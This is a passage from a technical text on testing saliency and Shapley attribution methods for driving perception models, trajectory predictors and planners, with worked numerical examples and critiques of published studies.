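Retraining requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Testing one saliency method on a driving detector at five levels of deletion, with five repeats each, would take 25 complete training runs. Generating the maps can require even more computation. At D-RISE's 70 seconds per image, generating maps for a training set of 100,000 images would take 81 days on one machine. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applies ROAR to only two methods because of the computation required, even though its models are much smaller than a detector.

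Like any test that retrains the model, ROAR also shows what a new network needs rather than what the existing one used. It cannot score an individual map either. For example, a faithful map of the lidar detector PointPillars highlights number plates. If an engineer deleted the plates from every scene and retrained, the new detector could learn to use the edges of cars instead. If accuracy then hardly fell, the faithful map would get a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until every redundant copy of the same information is removed.

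The shape of the deleted area can reveal what was deleted. If a map follows the outline of a cyclist exactly, replacing those pixels with grey leaves a grey silhouette of the cyclist. A network trained on such images can learn to recognise the silhouette, so the most precise map may cause the smallest loss of accuracy.

According to *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), several studies after ROAR identified problems with fixed replacement values. Rong and colleagues proposed one response, ROAD (Remove and Debias), in 2022. It fills the deleted pixels with values that blend into the surrounding image, so the result stays closer to the network's training images. An engineer can then test the original network, which is the one that needs explaining, without retraining it. This avoids most of the computation.

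A deletion test that paints pixels black would give a low score to a map that correctly highlighted the pedestrian's black coat. Infilling the coat with the colour of the pale wall would raise the map's score.

The test result then also depends on the infilling method. If an engineer deletes only the wheels of a bicycle, a simple method that blends neighbouring colours may leave a smear as unlike the training images as a grey patch. A powerful image generator may instead draw new wheels under the rider. The score would then stay high, so the map would appear to have highlighted something unimportant.

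Deleting a van from a lidar scan leaves a gap in the ground points, which a detector like PointPillars can use to find the van. Realistic infilling would have to fill that gap with the points the laser would have recorded without the van, including those from any cyclist behind it.

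## When attributions change or contradict each other

An engineer who explains a braking event with a saliency map may get a different map for the next frame, or from a second method applied to the same frame. Sometimes the explanation method is at fault. But the network may also have used different evidence in the next frame, or the two methods may measure different things.

### What stability measures

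Stability compares the change in an attribution with the change in the input. If φ(x) is the list of scores for input x, one way to measure it is

$$S(x)=\max_{x'\text{ near }x}\frac{\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for distance and x′ ranges over inputs close to x. A small S means that small changes to the input barely affect the scores. David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations, and according to *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) they found that common methods score poorly on measures of this property.

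A method that draws the same map for every image gets the best possible score, S = 0, while a method that correctly describes the model can score badly. For example, the earlier detector's confidence equals the weaker of two cues, the visible wheel and the rider's outline. With the wheel at 0.99 and the outline at 1.00, the gradient is 1 for the wheel and 0 for the outline. If the wheel rises to 1.01, the gradient is 0 for the wheel and 1 for the outline. Both gradients are correct, but they differ by about 1.41 after an input change of 0.02, a ratio of about 71. Shapley values with a zero baseline go from 0.495 each to 0.5 each, a ratio of only 0.35, but they don't show that the detector has switched cues.

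It is therefore fair to expect stable attributions only if the model's computation has not changed. Similar outputs, such as the confidences in the example, which differed by only 0.01, don't guarantee this. An engineer without access to the network's internals can weaken each cue slightly in both images and check whether the output responds in the same way.

### Consecutive video frames

Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart seem ideal for testing whether attributions are stable, because the scene has hardly changed. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026) describes measures for such comparisons in ultrasound videos of the heart, including the correlation between successive Grad-CAM maps, the distance the map's centre moves, and the overlap between the most salient 20% of each map.

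Those measures suit an organ that stays in roughly the same place. On a road, if a cyclist 60 pixels wide moves 20 pixels sideways, the new map has an overlap of only 0.5 with the previous one, even if the highlighted area follows the cyclist perfectly. An engineer has to shift and resize the first map to match the cyclist's new box before comparing the two.

The detector may also have changed its output between frames. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a driving scenario in which the detector's confidence fluctuated so much that its detections became inconsistent over time. If confidence drops from 0.8 to 0.3 in a tenth of a second, something in the computation has changed, and a faithful attribution map may have to change too.

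Some methods produce maps that change smoothly from frame to frame by design. The algorithm in *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2024) computes a saliency map for the first frame, then moves and rescales it to follow the tracked object, which saves a lot of computation. However, if the detector stops using the wheels and starts using the rider's jacket, the map still gives the wheels the highest scores. Its smoothness comes from the tracker, so it isn't evidence that the detector used the same cues throughout.

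### Fog, noise and darkness

Suppose a detector recognises a cyclist by the wheels on a clear day but by the rear light in fog. A faithful attribution map would highlight the wheels in the clear image and the light in the foggy one. A map that highlighted the wheels in both would be more stable, but wrong about what the detector used in fog.

Weather often changes a detector's output as well as the evidence behind it. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin and Das (2026) trained detectors only on clear daytime scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The transformer detector DETR had the lowest robustness score, and the confidence of YOLO-family detectors most closely matched how often they were right. Before comparing attribution maps from clear and foggy scenes, an engineer should therefore check whether the detection is still the same.

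An experiment with a one-tenth-scale car shows how hard it is to tell whether the attribution method or the network is responsible when maps change. In *Depth Matters*, Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2025) picked four steering networks that had driven five laps of an indoor track without crashing. When they added noise to the input, three of the four crashed. They also compared the networks' VisualBackProp maps with and without noise. The surviving network's maps were 86% similar, falling to 75% and 67% at two higher noise levels. The other three networks' maps changed more.

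The changes in those three networks' maps can't count against VisualBackProp, because the crashes show that the networks' behaviour had changed too. The car that didn't crash is a better test of stability, but an imperfect one, since a car can complete a lap while steering somewhat differently at every moment.

*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), a larger study, examined written reasons instead of saliency maps. It tested Alpamayo R1, a driving model that outputs a path and a sentence explaining it, by altering the camera images of 1,996 recorded scenes in eight ways, using noise, fog and changes in brightness. When the sentence changed, the path moved by 21.8 m on average, compared with 4.1 m when the sentence stayed the same. These figures combine the shifts of all 64 points on the path into one distance, equivalent to about 2.7 m and 0.5 m per point.

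Darkening the images changed 39% of the sentences, and in 52% of the darkened scenes the path moved by more than 5 m on the combined measure. The average error, measured against the recorded path, rose by only 0.05 m, so the new paths were on average about as close to the recorded drive as before. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that the reasoning changed while the path stayed almost the same, which would make darkening an exception, but the paths seem to have changed too.

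The study also suggests that stability alone is not a good reason to trust an explanation. When the sentence stayed the same under the heaviest noise, the path still moved by 8.6 m on average, about twice the average for all unchanged sentences. The sentences are a second output of the model, not attributions, so the result may not apply to saliency maps. Neither this study nor the one with the small car measured how much a detector's attributions vary while its computation stays fixed.

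### Finding the cause of a change

When two maps differ, an engineer can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | How to isolate it | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Repeat the method on the same image with new random samples | More samples |
| Image segmentation | Keep the image and use many samples, but divide it into different patches | Fixed patches, or an average over several divisions |
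| Baseline | Keep everything else and change what replaces a hidden feature | A baseline that fits the question |
| Sensor noise or weather | Alter the image and keep the method's settings fixed | Nothing, if the network now uses different evidence |

Repeated runs on an unchanged image should come first, because they show how much variation the method produces by itself. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* uses such runs to measure a "seed-noise floor" for LIME and SHAP. If the attributions for a clear and a foggy image differ by less than this floor, the difference is not evidence that fog had an effect.

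Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples. Suppose the true RISE scores are 0.62 for a bicycle's front wheel and 0.60 for the rider's helmet, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.018, as with 1,000 masks in the earlier example. If the two errors are independent, the helmet ranks above the wheel in about one map in five. With 16,000 masks, the errors are a quarter of the size and the wrong order appears in fewer than one in 1,000 maps, but at 25 milliseconds per run, each map takes almost seven minutes.

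*Inpainting Insights* (2026) measured this kind of error separately by computing ten LIME explanations for each of 100 images, keeping the patches the same and changing only the random samples. The ten most important patches had an average agreement of 0.889 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Two LIME variants that fill hidden patches with realistic content scored 0.852 and 0.723, so realistic infilling did not make the rankings more repeatable. LIME can be much less repeatable on other data. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), agreement between repeats was only 0.136 on a different scale, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

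Gradients have no sampling error, so a plain gradient map is identical every time. Repeating it therefore can't reveal errors from the other causes.

Using more samples does not fix segmentation errors. If one patch contains both a bicycle's front wheel and the kerb next to it, LIME gives the kerb the wheel's score. Fog makes this worse because it lowers the contrast that many segmentation programs use to separate patches. Differences between the attributions for a clear and a foggy image may then come partly from how each image was divided. With simulated fog, an engineer can avoid this by reusing the patches from the clear image.

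Display software can also make a region's score appear to change when it hasn't. Many programs rescale each map so that its highest value is 1. If the cyclist's score stays at 0.5 while a patch of glare rises from 0.1 to 2, the cyclist's displayed value falls from 1 to 0.25. Comparing the original scores avoids this, but even those may lack a common scale. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a study of driving images, shows that the scores from several relatives of Grad-CAM do not add up to the network's output. This makes maps from different models difficult to compare.

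### A shift that the network cancels out

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) added a constant to a network's input and adjusted its first layer to cancel it, so the computation provably stayed the same. In the simplest version, a model with one weight, w = 2, and one input, x = 3, outputs 2 × 3 = 6. If an engineer adds 1 to the input and sets the bias (a constant that the model adds to its result) to −2, the output is still 2 × 4 − 2 = 6.

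| | Original model | Shifted input, adjusted bias |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 4 |
| Output | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline shifted from 0 to 1 | 6 | 6 |

The gradient times the input rises from 6 to 8 although the model's behaviour has not changed. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same two scores, and both pass the completeness check. The second model's output at zero is −2, so its scores should add up to 6 − (−2) = 8. The score changes because zero now represents the input that was −1 before the shift. Moving the baseline by the same amount as the input restores the score of 6.

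Kindermans and colleagues found the same effect in a network that recognises handwritten digits. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps before and after the shift. Integrated Gradients gave different maps with a baseline of zero, but identical ones when the baseline was the darkest value in the shifted data. This works only if every pixel shifts by the same amount. When they added a checkerboard pattern, a single darkest value could not match the shift at every pixel, and the checkerboard appeared in the map. Shifting the baseline separately at each pixel would solve this, but the engineer would have to know the pattern.

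A camera can produce the same kind of offset. Suppose one camera outputs a brightness of 10 in total darkness and another outputs 0, and the detector's first layer subtracts the extra 10. The detections are the same, so the explanations should be too, which requires a baseline of 10 for the first camera. Software that subtracts the average colour from every image causes a similar problem. After the subtraction, zero represents the average colour rather than black, so two engineers who both report "a zero baseline" may have used different ones.

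Sun glare is different, because the network doesn't cancel it. If the input of the one-weight model rises to 4 and the bias stays at 0, the output rises to 8, so an attribution of 8 is correct. Shifting the baseline along with the glare would hide the glare's effect.

Some changes of units also alter plain gradients. If an engineer doubles the input to 6 and halves the weight to 1, the output is still 6, but the gradient falls from 2 to 1. In this case, the gradient times the input stays the same.

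### When methods rank features differently

Different methods can also contradict each other on a single prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 of them had often encountered such contradictions. Most compared the top features, their order and their signs, but almost none compared the scores, because they thought scores from different methods couldn't be compared.

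Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement on tables, text and images. For an image classifier, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked image patches in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked pixels in almost unrelated orders, with a correlation of 0.001. These figures don't show that gradient methods disagree more in general, because one comparison used patches and the other used single pixels. Many pixels probably have scores close to zero, so their order may be mostly noise. Summing the gradient scores within each patch before ranking the patches would have made the comparison fairer.

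Two methods can also disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a detector's confidence is 0.6 × min(r, 1) + 0.1 × j, where r is the brightness of a bicycle reflector and j is the brightness of the rider's jacket. If r and j are both 2, the confidence is 0.8. The gradient is 0 for the reflector and 0.1 for the jacket, so the jacket ranks first. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives the reflector 0.6 and the jacket 0.2, so the reflector ranks first. Both rankings are right because dimming the reflector slightly has no effect, but blacking it out lowers the confidence three times as much as blacking out the jacket.

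Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 data scientists from universities and companies and asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

A majority vote among methods would not solve the problem. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, reports the objection that using agreement as a test assumes one of the methods is already nearly correct. Methods can also agree because they share a weakness. For example, if LIME and RISE both hide pixels by turning them black, both overlook a pedestrian's black coat. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, but this produces a different model, whose explanations agree partly because it was trained that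 way. People can also manipulate explanations to make a faulty model look acceptable.

### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some questions about a model have no reliable answer in its attributions. Suppose the gap to the car ahead is 20 m and an engineer wants to know whether the planner would brake harder if the gap were slightly shorter. The theorem has five premises:

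1. The question concerns the output when one feature varies within a limited range, here from 18 to 22 m.
2. The method is complete, so its scores add up to the output minus the average output on the baseline.
3. The method is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. This is close to the additivity axiom for Shapley values.
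4. The baseline includes values outside the range in question, such as a gap of 60 m.
5. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models that behave in any chosen way inside the range and follow almost any pattern of connected straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal removal are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if an engineer sees only these methods' scores, no rule for interpreting them can guarantee a better result than guessing.

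Three planners that respond only to the gap show why. The baseline is a gap of 60 m, and straight lines connect the values in the table:

| Gap | Planner D | Planner E | Planner F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m | 5 m/s² | 3 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
| 20 m (now) | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 4 m/s² |
| 22 m | 3 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 60 m (baseline) | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Score for the gap | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Linearity and completeness give every other feature a score of zero, so the gap's score is the whole difference between the outputs at 20 m and 60 m. Planner D brakes harder as the gap shrinks and planner E brakes less, but their scores are identical. Any rule that infers this behaviour from the scores and is right for D with probability p is therefore right for E with probability 1 − p. Planners D and F have different scores although they behave identically between 18 and 22 m. The same proof works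 for any pair of behaviours the engineer might want to tell apart.

The scores are still meaningful despite the theorem. A score of 4 correctly measures how much harder planners D and E brake at 20 m than at 60 m, but it doesn't describe what happens near 20 m. The theorem doesn't apply if the engineer knows the model is simple. In a linear model, for example, the engineer can work out how the output responds to a feature from the feature's score and its distance from the baseline. The plain gradient is enough to show how the output responds to very small changes. At 20 m it is −0.5 for planner D and +0.5 for planner E.

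The guarantee also concerns the worst case over all models in the class, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images, with ten networks for each. They checked whether the scores could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did on the images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they provide little evidence about whether a map can show that a detector relies on a whole van.

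*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if equally good models rank those features differently.

### Asking the model directly

Despite these theorems, an engineer can tell planners D and E apart by running the planner twice, at gaps of 18 m and 22 m. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this approach and show how many runs it takes when the output might change anywhere within a range.

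Calculating how many random tests are needed to detect a change in a planner's output requires a limit on how fast that output can change. Suppose a planner's braking changes by at most 1 m/s² per metre of gap, and an engineer wants to detect any change of at least 0.1 m/s² from its present braking as the gap grows by up to 2 m. If such a change occurs, braking must differ from its present value over at least 0.1 m of the range, or 5% of it. Running the planner at 45 randomly chosen gaps has at least a 90% chance of testing a gap where braking differs, and takes under half a second at 10 milliseconds per run. If the planner can switch abruptly from one action to another, there is no such limit, and the random gaps could miss a narrow interval in which it behaves differently.

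The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten features that needs roughly 20,000 runs, which would take a little over three minutes at the same speed. An engineer can therefore test a handful of road users or state variables directly, but not every combination of pixels in a camera image. A saliency map can help the engineer choose what to test. If it highlights a parked van, the engineer can remove the van and run the detector again.

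## Which road users influence a trajectory predictor

A trajectory predictor receives a separate track of past positions for each road user, so an engineer who wants to know why it expects a cyclist to swing out can treat each road user as one feature. A scene might have 30 road users, which, unlike the pixels of a camera image, are few enough to delete one at a time to measure how the prediction changes. Deleting a road user also usually leaves a realistic scene, unlike covering part of an image with a grey patch. The resulting scores help answer questions people ask after a crash, such as whether the oncoming car affected the prediction.

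Below, the target is the road user whose path the model predicts, and its neighbours are all the other road users in the scene.

### Hiding a road user from the predictor

In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) studied predictors that represent a scene as a graph with a link from each neighbour to the target. They removed a neighbour by cutting its link. Predictors of this kind often average the information from all linked neighbours, so cutting one of three links raises the weight of each remaining neighbour from 1/3 to 1/2. The forecast can then change even if the removed neighbour was irrelevant.

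In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) masked the track instead. Each track in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset has a flag at every time step marking whether the measurement is valid, and they set all of the masked track's flags to false. They also checked that each predictor then ignored the rest of the track's data, since it could otherwise treat the leftover values as a real vehicle.

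Another option is to replace a neighbour with a road user from a different scene. This keeps the number of neighbours the same, so it tests the effect of that particular neighbour rather than the effect of having one more. The target's own past can't be left out, so Makansi and colleagues replaced it with a stationary track.

A cyclist who slowed down for an oncoming car still slows down in the recording after an engineer deletes the car, whichever deletion method the engineer uses. The predictor can pick up the car's effect from the cyclist's speed, so a low attribution score for the car does not show that the car had no influence on the cyclist.

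### Displacement error and negative log-likelihood

Studies of trajectory predictors mostly attribute accuracy rather than the forecast itself, so they need a measure of error. Displacement error is the distance between the predicted and the recorded position. Its average over all time steps is the average displacement error (ADE), and its value at the last step is the final displacement error (FDE). Since a predictor returns several possible paths, researchers usually report the error of the best one. For K paths over T time steps,

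$$\mathrm{minADE}_K=\min_{k\le K}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y^{(k)}_t-y_t\rVert$$

where ŷ is a predicted position and y the recorded one.

Suppose a predictor assigns a probability of 0.7 that the cyclist will swing out and 0.3 that the cyclist will stop behind the van. The cyclist swings out, and the matching path is off by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 m at four time steps. The minADE is 0.5 m and the minFDE is 0.8 m. Both would be the same if the predictor had assigned swinging out a probability of only 0.1, but a planner that relied on that forecast might pass too close.

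Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes the probabilities into account. It is −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor assigned to what happened, so lower is better. In the example, it is 0.36 for a probability of 0.7 and 2.30 for 0.1. Real predictors spread probability over continuous positions, so p is a density and the NLL can be negative. Its scale depends on the units and the number of time steps, so only differences on the same task are meaningful.

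### The target's own past

Makansi and colleagues computed Shapley values for the accuracy of predictors published in 2020, including Trajectron++ and PECNet. They summarised the neighbours' contribution by averaging the value of the most helpful neighbour in each scene over all scenes. They also added random road users from other scenes or times, whose values should be close to zero.

On nuScenes and two collections of mostly pedestrian tracks, the target's own past contributed by far the most. The most helpful neighbour contributed almost nothing, about as much as a random one. Deleting all the neighbours from nuScenes scenes did not change Trajectron++'s minADE (0.49) or minFDE (0.77). Picking the most helpful neighbour in each scene biases the score upwards, so a near-zero score is fairly strong evidence that these predictors gained little from neighbours.

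The small Shapley values for neighbouring road users are weaker evidence about why the predictor made little use of them. Makansi and colleagues ran the same analysis on tracks of professional basketball players, where deleting the other players and the ball raised Trajectron++'s minFDE by 69%. The predictor could therefore learn interactions when they mattered enough. On the driving data, either the neighbours rarely affected the target's path or the predictor failed to learn that they did. Makansi and colleagues note that researchers can't tell which from a small Shapley value unless they already know that an influence exists.

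### Asking people which road users matter

Roelofs and colleagues at Google and Waymo tried to supply that knowledge with human labels. Labellers watched 20-second recordings and marked every road user whose presence would influence a human driver in any way. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if any of them marked it. Of the causal road users, 24% were marked by only one labeller. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were causal. Their average distance was 28 m, compared with 49 m for all road users.

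The labels cover only influences on the car that made the recording, because the labellers saw the scene through its sensors. The benchmark therefore uses this car as the target, and the predictor forecasts its path as it would any other road user's. This is a different task from explaining the car's own planner.

Roelofs and colleagues then deleted different groups of neighbours and measured how much each scene's minADE changed, in either direction. These are the averages over six versions of three predictors:

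| Neighbours deleted | Average change in minADE |
|---|---|
| All causal | 0.145 m |
| All non-causal | 0.131 m |
| As many non-causal as there are causal | 0.051 m |
| All stationary | 0.089 m |

Removing the non-causal neighbours changed the error by 25% to 38% of its original value, depending on the predictor. These percentages include both increases and decreases in error. The error of the predictor MultiPath++ changed by an average of 0.141 m per scene, but its average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 m because the forecast improved in 43% of the scenes. The benchmark mainly shows that forecasts depend on road users that people consider irrelevant, not that forecasts become much worse without those road users.

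Roelofs and colleagues suggest several reasons for this dependence. A predictor may infer the drivable area from parked cars instead of the map. After one deletion, MultiPath++ predicted a right turn in the middle of a straight road. The predictor may also have memorised accidental patterns. Training on all the data instead of a tenth reduced the relative change from 37% to 25%. The emptied scene may also be unfamiliar, since deleting all non-causal neighbours usually removes most of the traffic.

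Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) show in *ControlledShifts* how hard it is to separate such causes. They trained predictors on the less crowded scenes and tested them on the most crowded 15% after deleting the non-causal neighbours from those scenes. The minFDE of four learned predictors was 21% to 27% higher than on familiar scenes. But it was also 12% higher for a simple predictor that the deletion could not have affected, because it received only the target's past. Part of the increase must therefore come from the scenes themselves.

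The labels have weaknesses too. In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) point out that labellers judged road users one at a time, while the benchmark deletes them in groups. A group can matter even if no single member does, as when two pedestrians block the same lane. The labellers were also not required to trace indirect influence, such as the first car in a queue making those behind it brake.

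Rahimi and colleagues avoided human labels by simulating pedestrians and rerunning each scene without one of them to measure that pedestrian's true effect on the target. Six predictors estimated this effect with an error of at most 0.05 for pedestrians who had no effect, but between 0.33 and 0.72 for those who directly affected the target. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that predictors are already fairly robust to irrelevant neighbours. The small errors alone don't prove this, since a predictor that ignored everyone would have no error for irrelevant neighbours. The predictor they examined most closely tended to underestimate real influences, especially indirect ones.

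### Helpful and harmful neighbours

Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, returned to Shapley values with newer predictors. They estimated each neighbour's value for the NLL by sampling random orders. A neighbour with a negative value lowers the error, and they call it a Super Agent. They call neighbours that raise the error Confounding Agents. They then compared each predictor's error with all neighbours, with only the helpful ones, and with none:

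| Predictor and dataset | Measure | All | Only helpful | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QEANet, nuScenes | NLL | 20.1 | 18.3 | 21.0 |
| LAformer, nuScenes | NLL | 36.9 | 32.2 | 38.5 |
| QEANet, nuScenes | minADE, 10 paths | 1.05 m | 0.96 m | 1.12 m |
| MTR, Waymo | minADE | 0.700 m | 0.695 m | 0.893 m |
| EDA, Waymo | minADE | 0.673 m | 0.667 m | 0.841 m |
| BeTop, Waymo | minADE | 0.988 m | 0.912 m | 1.221 m |

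The helpful neighbours lower QEANet's NLL by 2.7 compared with using none, but adding the rest raises it by 1.8. When Jost and colleagues added neighbours from most to least helpful, the error fell and then rose again. The rise was much smaller on scenes from the training set, which suggests that QEANet had learned accidental patterns that did not carry over to new scenes.

The size of this cancellation effect varies a lot, although Jost and colleagues present it as a general flaw. In the Waymo scenes, neighbours reduce MTR's minADE by 22%, and leaving out the harmful ones hardly improves it further. The same is true of EDA. BeTop, which forecasts two road users jointly, gains from neighbours but would do noticeably better without the harmful ones. So the 2021 finding that neighbours contribute almost nothing doesn't hold for these newer predictors, at least on Waymo data.

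### Choosing neighbours after the event

The figure of 18.3 needs careful interpretation because Jost and colleagues used the recorded future to decide which neighbours were helpful, then scored the predictor against the same future. They acknowledge that this selection requires knowing the true outcome, so a car on the road could not make it.

Selecting neighbours this way lowers the error even if they contain no information. Suppose the target always ends up 2 m to the left or right of the position predicted without neighbours. Two neighbours each shift the prediction by 0.5 m, in a direction unrelated to where the target goes. With both neighbours, the average error is still 2 m, because the shifts help as often as they hurt. Keeping only the neighbours that shifted the prediction the right way leaves one on average and lowers the average error to 1.5 m. The predictor has nothing to learn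 from these neighbours, but the result makes some look helpful and others harmful.

The comparison between 20.1 and 21.0 avoids this problem because it involves no selection. It shows that neighbours helped QEANet overall, although a street with no neighbours may be unfamiliar to the predictor and so increase its error. The NLL of 18.3 is better read as a limit that nobody knows how to reach than as the score QEANet would get if it ignored distractions.

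Jost and colleagues don't report either of two further tests that could show how much of the gain is real. One is to choose the helpful neighbours with four trained models and measure the error of a fifth. A neighbour that carries information about the target's path should help the fifth model too. The other is to insert random road users from other scenes, keep those that happen to help, and subtract their gain.

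### Differences between training runs

Jost and colleagues also checked whether the attributions were repeatable by computing them five times for one trained QEANet model, changing only the random numbers it used to make forecasts. Most neighbours were either helpful every time or harmful every time. Then they trained five models with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. The attributions from these models differed on which neighbours were helpful nearly as much as random labels would. Random labels would match across all five models for about 6% of the neighbours.

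If repeated runs of one model agree on whether a neighbour is helpful, the result isn't due to random variation in the model's forecasts. This agreement doesn't show that the neighbour provides useful information. In the example with the 0.5 m shifts, a fixed model would give the same attributions every time, while separately trained models would agree only by chance. Repetition also can't reveal an error caused by how the engineer removes a neighbour.

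The attributions were stable across repeated runs on one model, so most of the disagreement between the five models probably comes from real differences between them. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes, even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of a set of equally good models. After a crash, an investigator would need the exact version of the predictor that was in the car, because an explanation from a retrained version could list different road users without either explanation being wrong.

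But a neighbour can be helpful in one model and harmful in another even when both models use it the same way. Suppose it shifts the predicted endpoint 0.5 m to the left in both. Without it, one model's forecast is 1 m too far right and the other's is 1 m too far left. Including the neighbour therefore reduces the first model's error and increases the second's. Labelling neighbours only as helpful or harmful also gives a tiny contribution the same weight as a large one, so small differences between models can reverse many labels.

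A better comparison would measure each neighbour's effect on the forecast in scenes where the models predict the same path. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, applied a similar control to other tasks. They trained 100 networks per setting, varied one source of randomness at a time, and compared attributions only when two networks predicted the same class. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally led to the least overlap between the networks' most important features. They warn, however, that different attributions are not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms.

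### Human labels as a standard

Jost and colleagues compared Shapley values for five MTR models with labels from the Causal Agents benchmark. Neighbours that people had labelled as causal were only slightly more likely than chance to improve the forecast, and many made it worse. For non-causal neighbours, agreement between the five models matched the random baseline. Jost and colleagues conclude that MTR does not prioritise the road users that matter.

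However, the same paper's deletion test shows that MTR responds much more strongly to the road users that people marked as causal than to the others, even though the marked users' Shapley values often have the "wrong" sign. Removing the causal neighbours changed MTR's minADE by 62% on average, compared with 13% for the non-causal ones, although there are usually far fewer causal neighbours. In the original benchmark, the corresponding changes for MultiPath++ were almost equal, at 41% and 38%.

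The labels also don't exactly identify which neighbours help a predictor. Labellers marked anyone who affected the car at some point in 20 seconds, but each forecasting example lasts only 9.1 seconds, so a pedestrian labelled as causal may not have affected the car during the example. Even a road user who does affect the car may add nothing to the forecast. If the target car is already braking for a cyclist, its speed provides most of the information that the cyclist's position would.

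Conversely, a road user can help predict the target's trajectory without affecting it. Suppose a lorry hides a red light from the self-driving car, and the cars in the next lane slow down for the light. They do not cause the target to stop, but they are good evidence that it will. Learning to use this evidence is valuable, although the predictor could then fail on a street where the lanes have separate signals.

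Agreement with human labels, like overlap with a hand-drawn box, measures only an explanation's plausibility, so the labels are the wrong standard for explanations. They are more useful as a standard for the predictor itself, because engineers can use them to find dependencies worth testing.

### What the information bottleneck changed

Jost and colleagues tried to make predictors more selective by adding a conditional information bottleneck. This module compresses what the network has extracted from the neighbours before combining it with the rest of the scene. Training minimises

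$$\mathcal L=-I(Y;T\mid X_2)+\beta\,I(X_1;T\mid X_2)$$

Here X₁ stands for the neighbours, X₂ for the target's own past, T for the compressed information about the neighbours and Y for the target's future path. I(A; B | C) measures how much A reveals about B when C is known. The first term rewards keeping information that improves the forecast beyond what the target's past provides. The second, weighted by β, penalises keeping anything else. The module needs no human labels.

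It improved the minADE of MTR and EDA by 1% to 2%. QEANet's NLL fell from 20.1 to 19.8, but it also fell slightly when the input contained no neighbours, so part of the gain did not come from making better use of them. The minADE of LAformer (with ten paths) and BeTop got worse. The clearest benefit was robustness to noise in the tracks. A small amount of noise changed LAformer's error by 0.35% instead of 1.06%.

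For MTR, the causal neighbours that helped all five models became more helpful, with their average Shapley value moving from −0.5 to about −3. However, the number of helpful causal neighbours did not rise, and agreement between training runs stayed low. Non-causal neighbours still matched the random baseline. Jost and colleagues acknowledge that the module doesn't enable a predictor to distinguish causal from non-causal neighbours.

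With the bottleneck, deleting non-causal neighbours changed MTR's error by 11.6% instead of 12.7%, a modest improvement. Deleting causal neighbours also had less effect (58% instead of 62%), which Jost and colleagues count as greater robustness too. This is doubtful because a predictor should respond when a cyclist in the target's path disappears from its input. A predictor that ignored all road users except the target would be perfectly robust on both measures.

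## Attribution for planners and driving policies

Deleting a road user from a planner's input changes what the car does, rather than only changing a forecast as it does with a trajectory predictor. Researchers have applied attribution to policies that read a handful of numbers, to networks that steer from camera images, and to planners that output a whole path. Some also use attribution maps to warn that a car is about to fail, which can work even if the maps don't explain anything.

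### SHAP on a car-following policy

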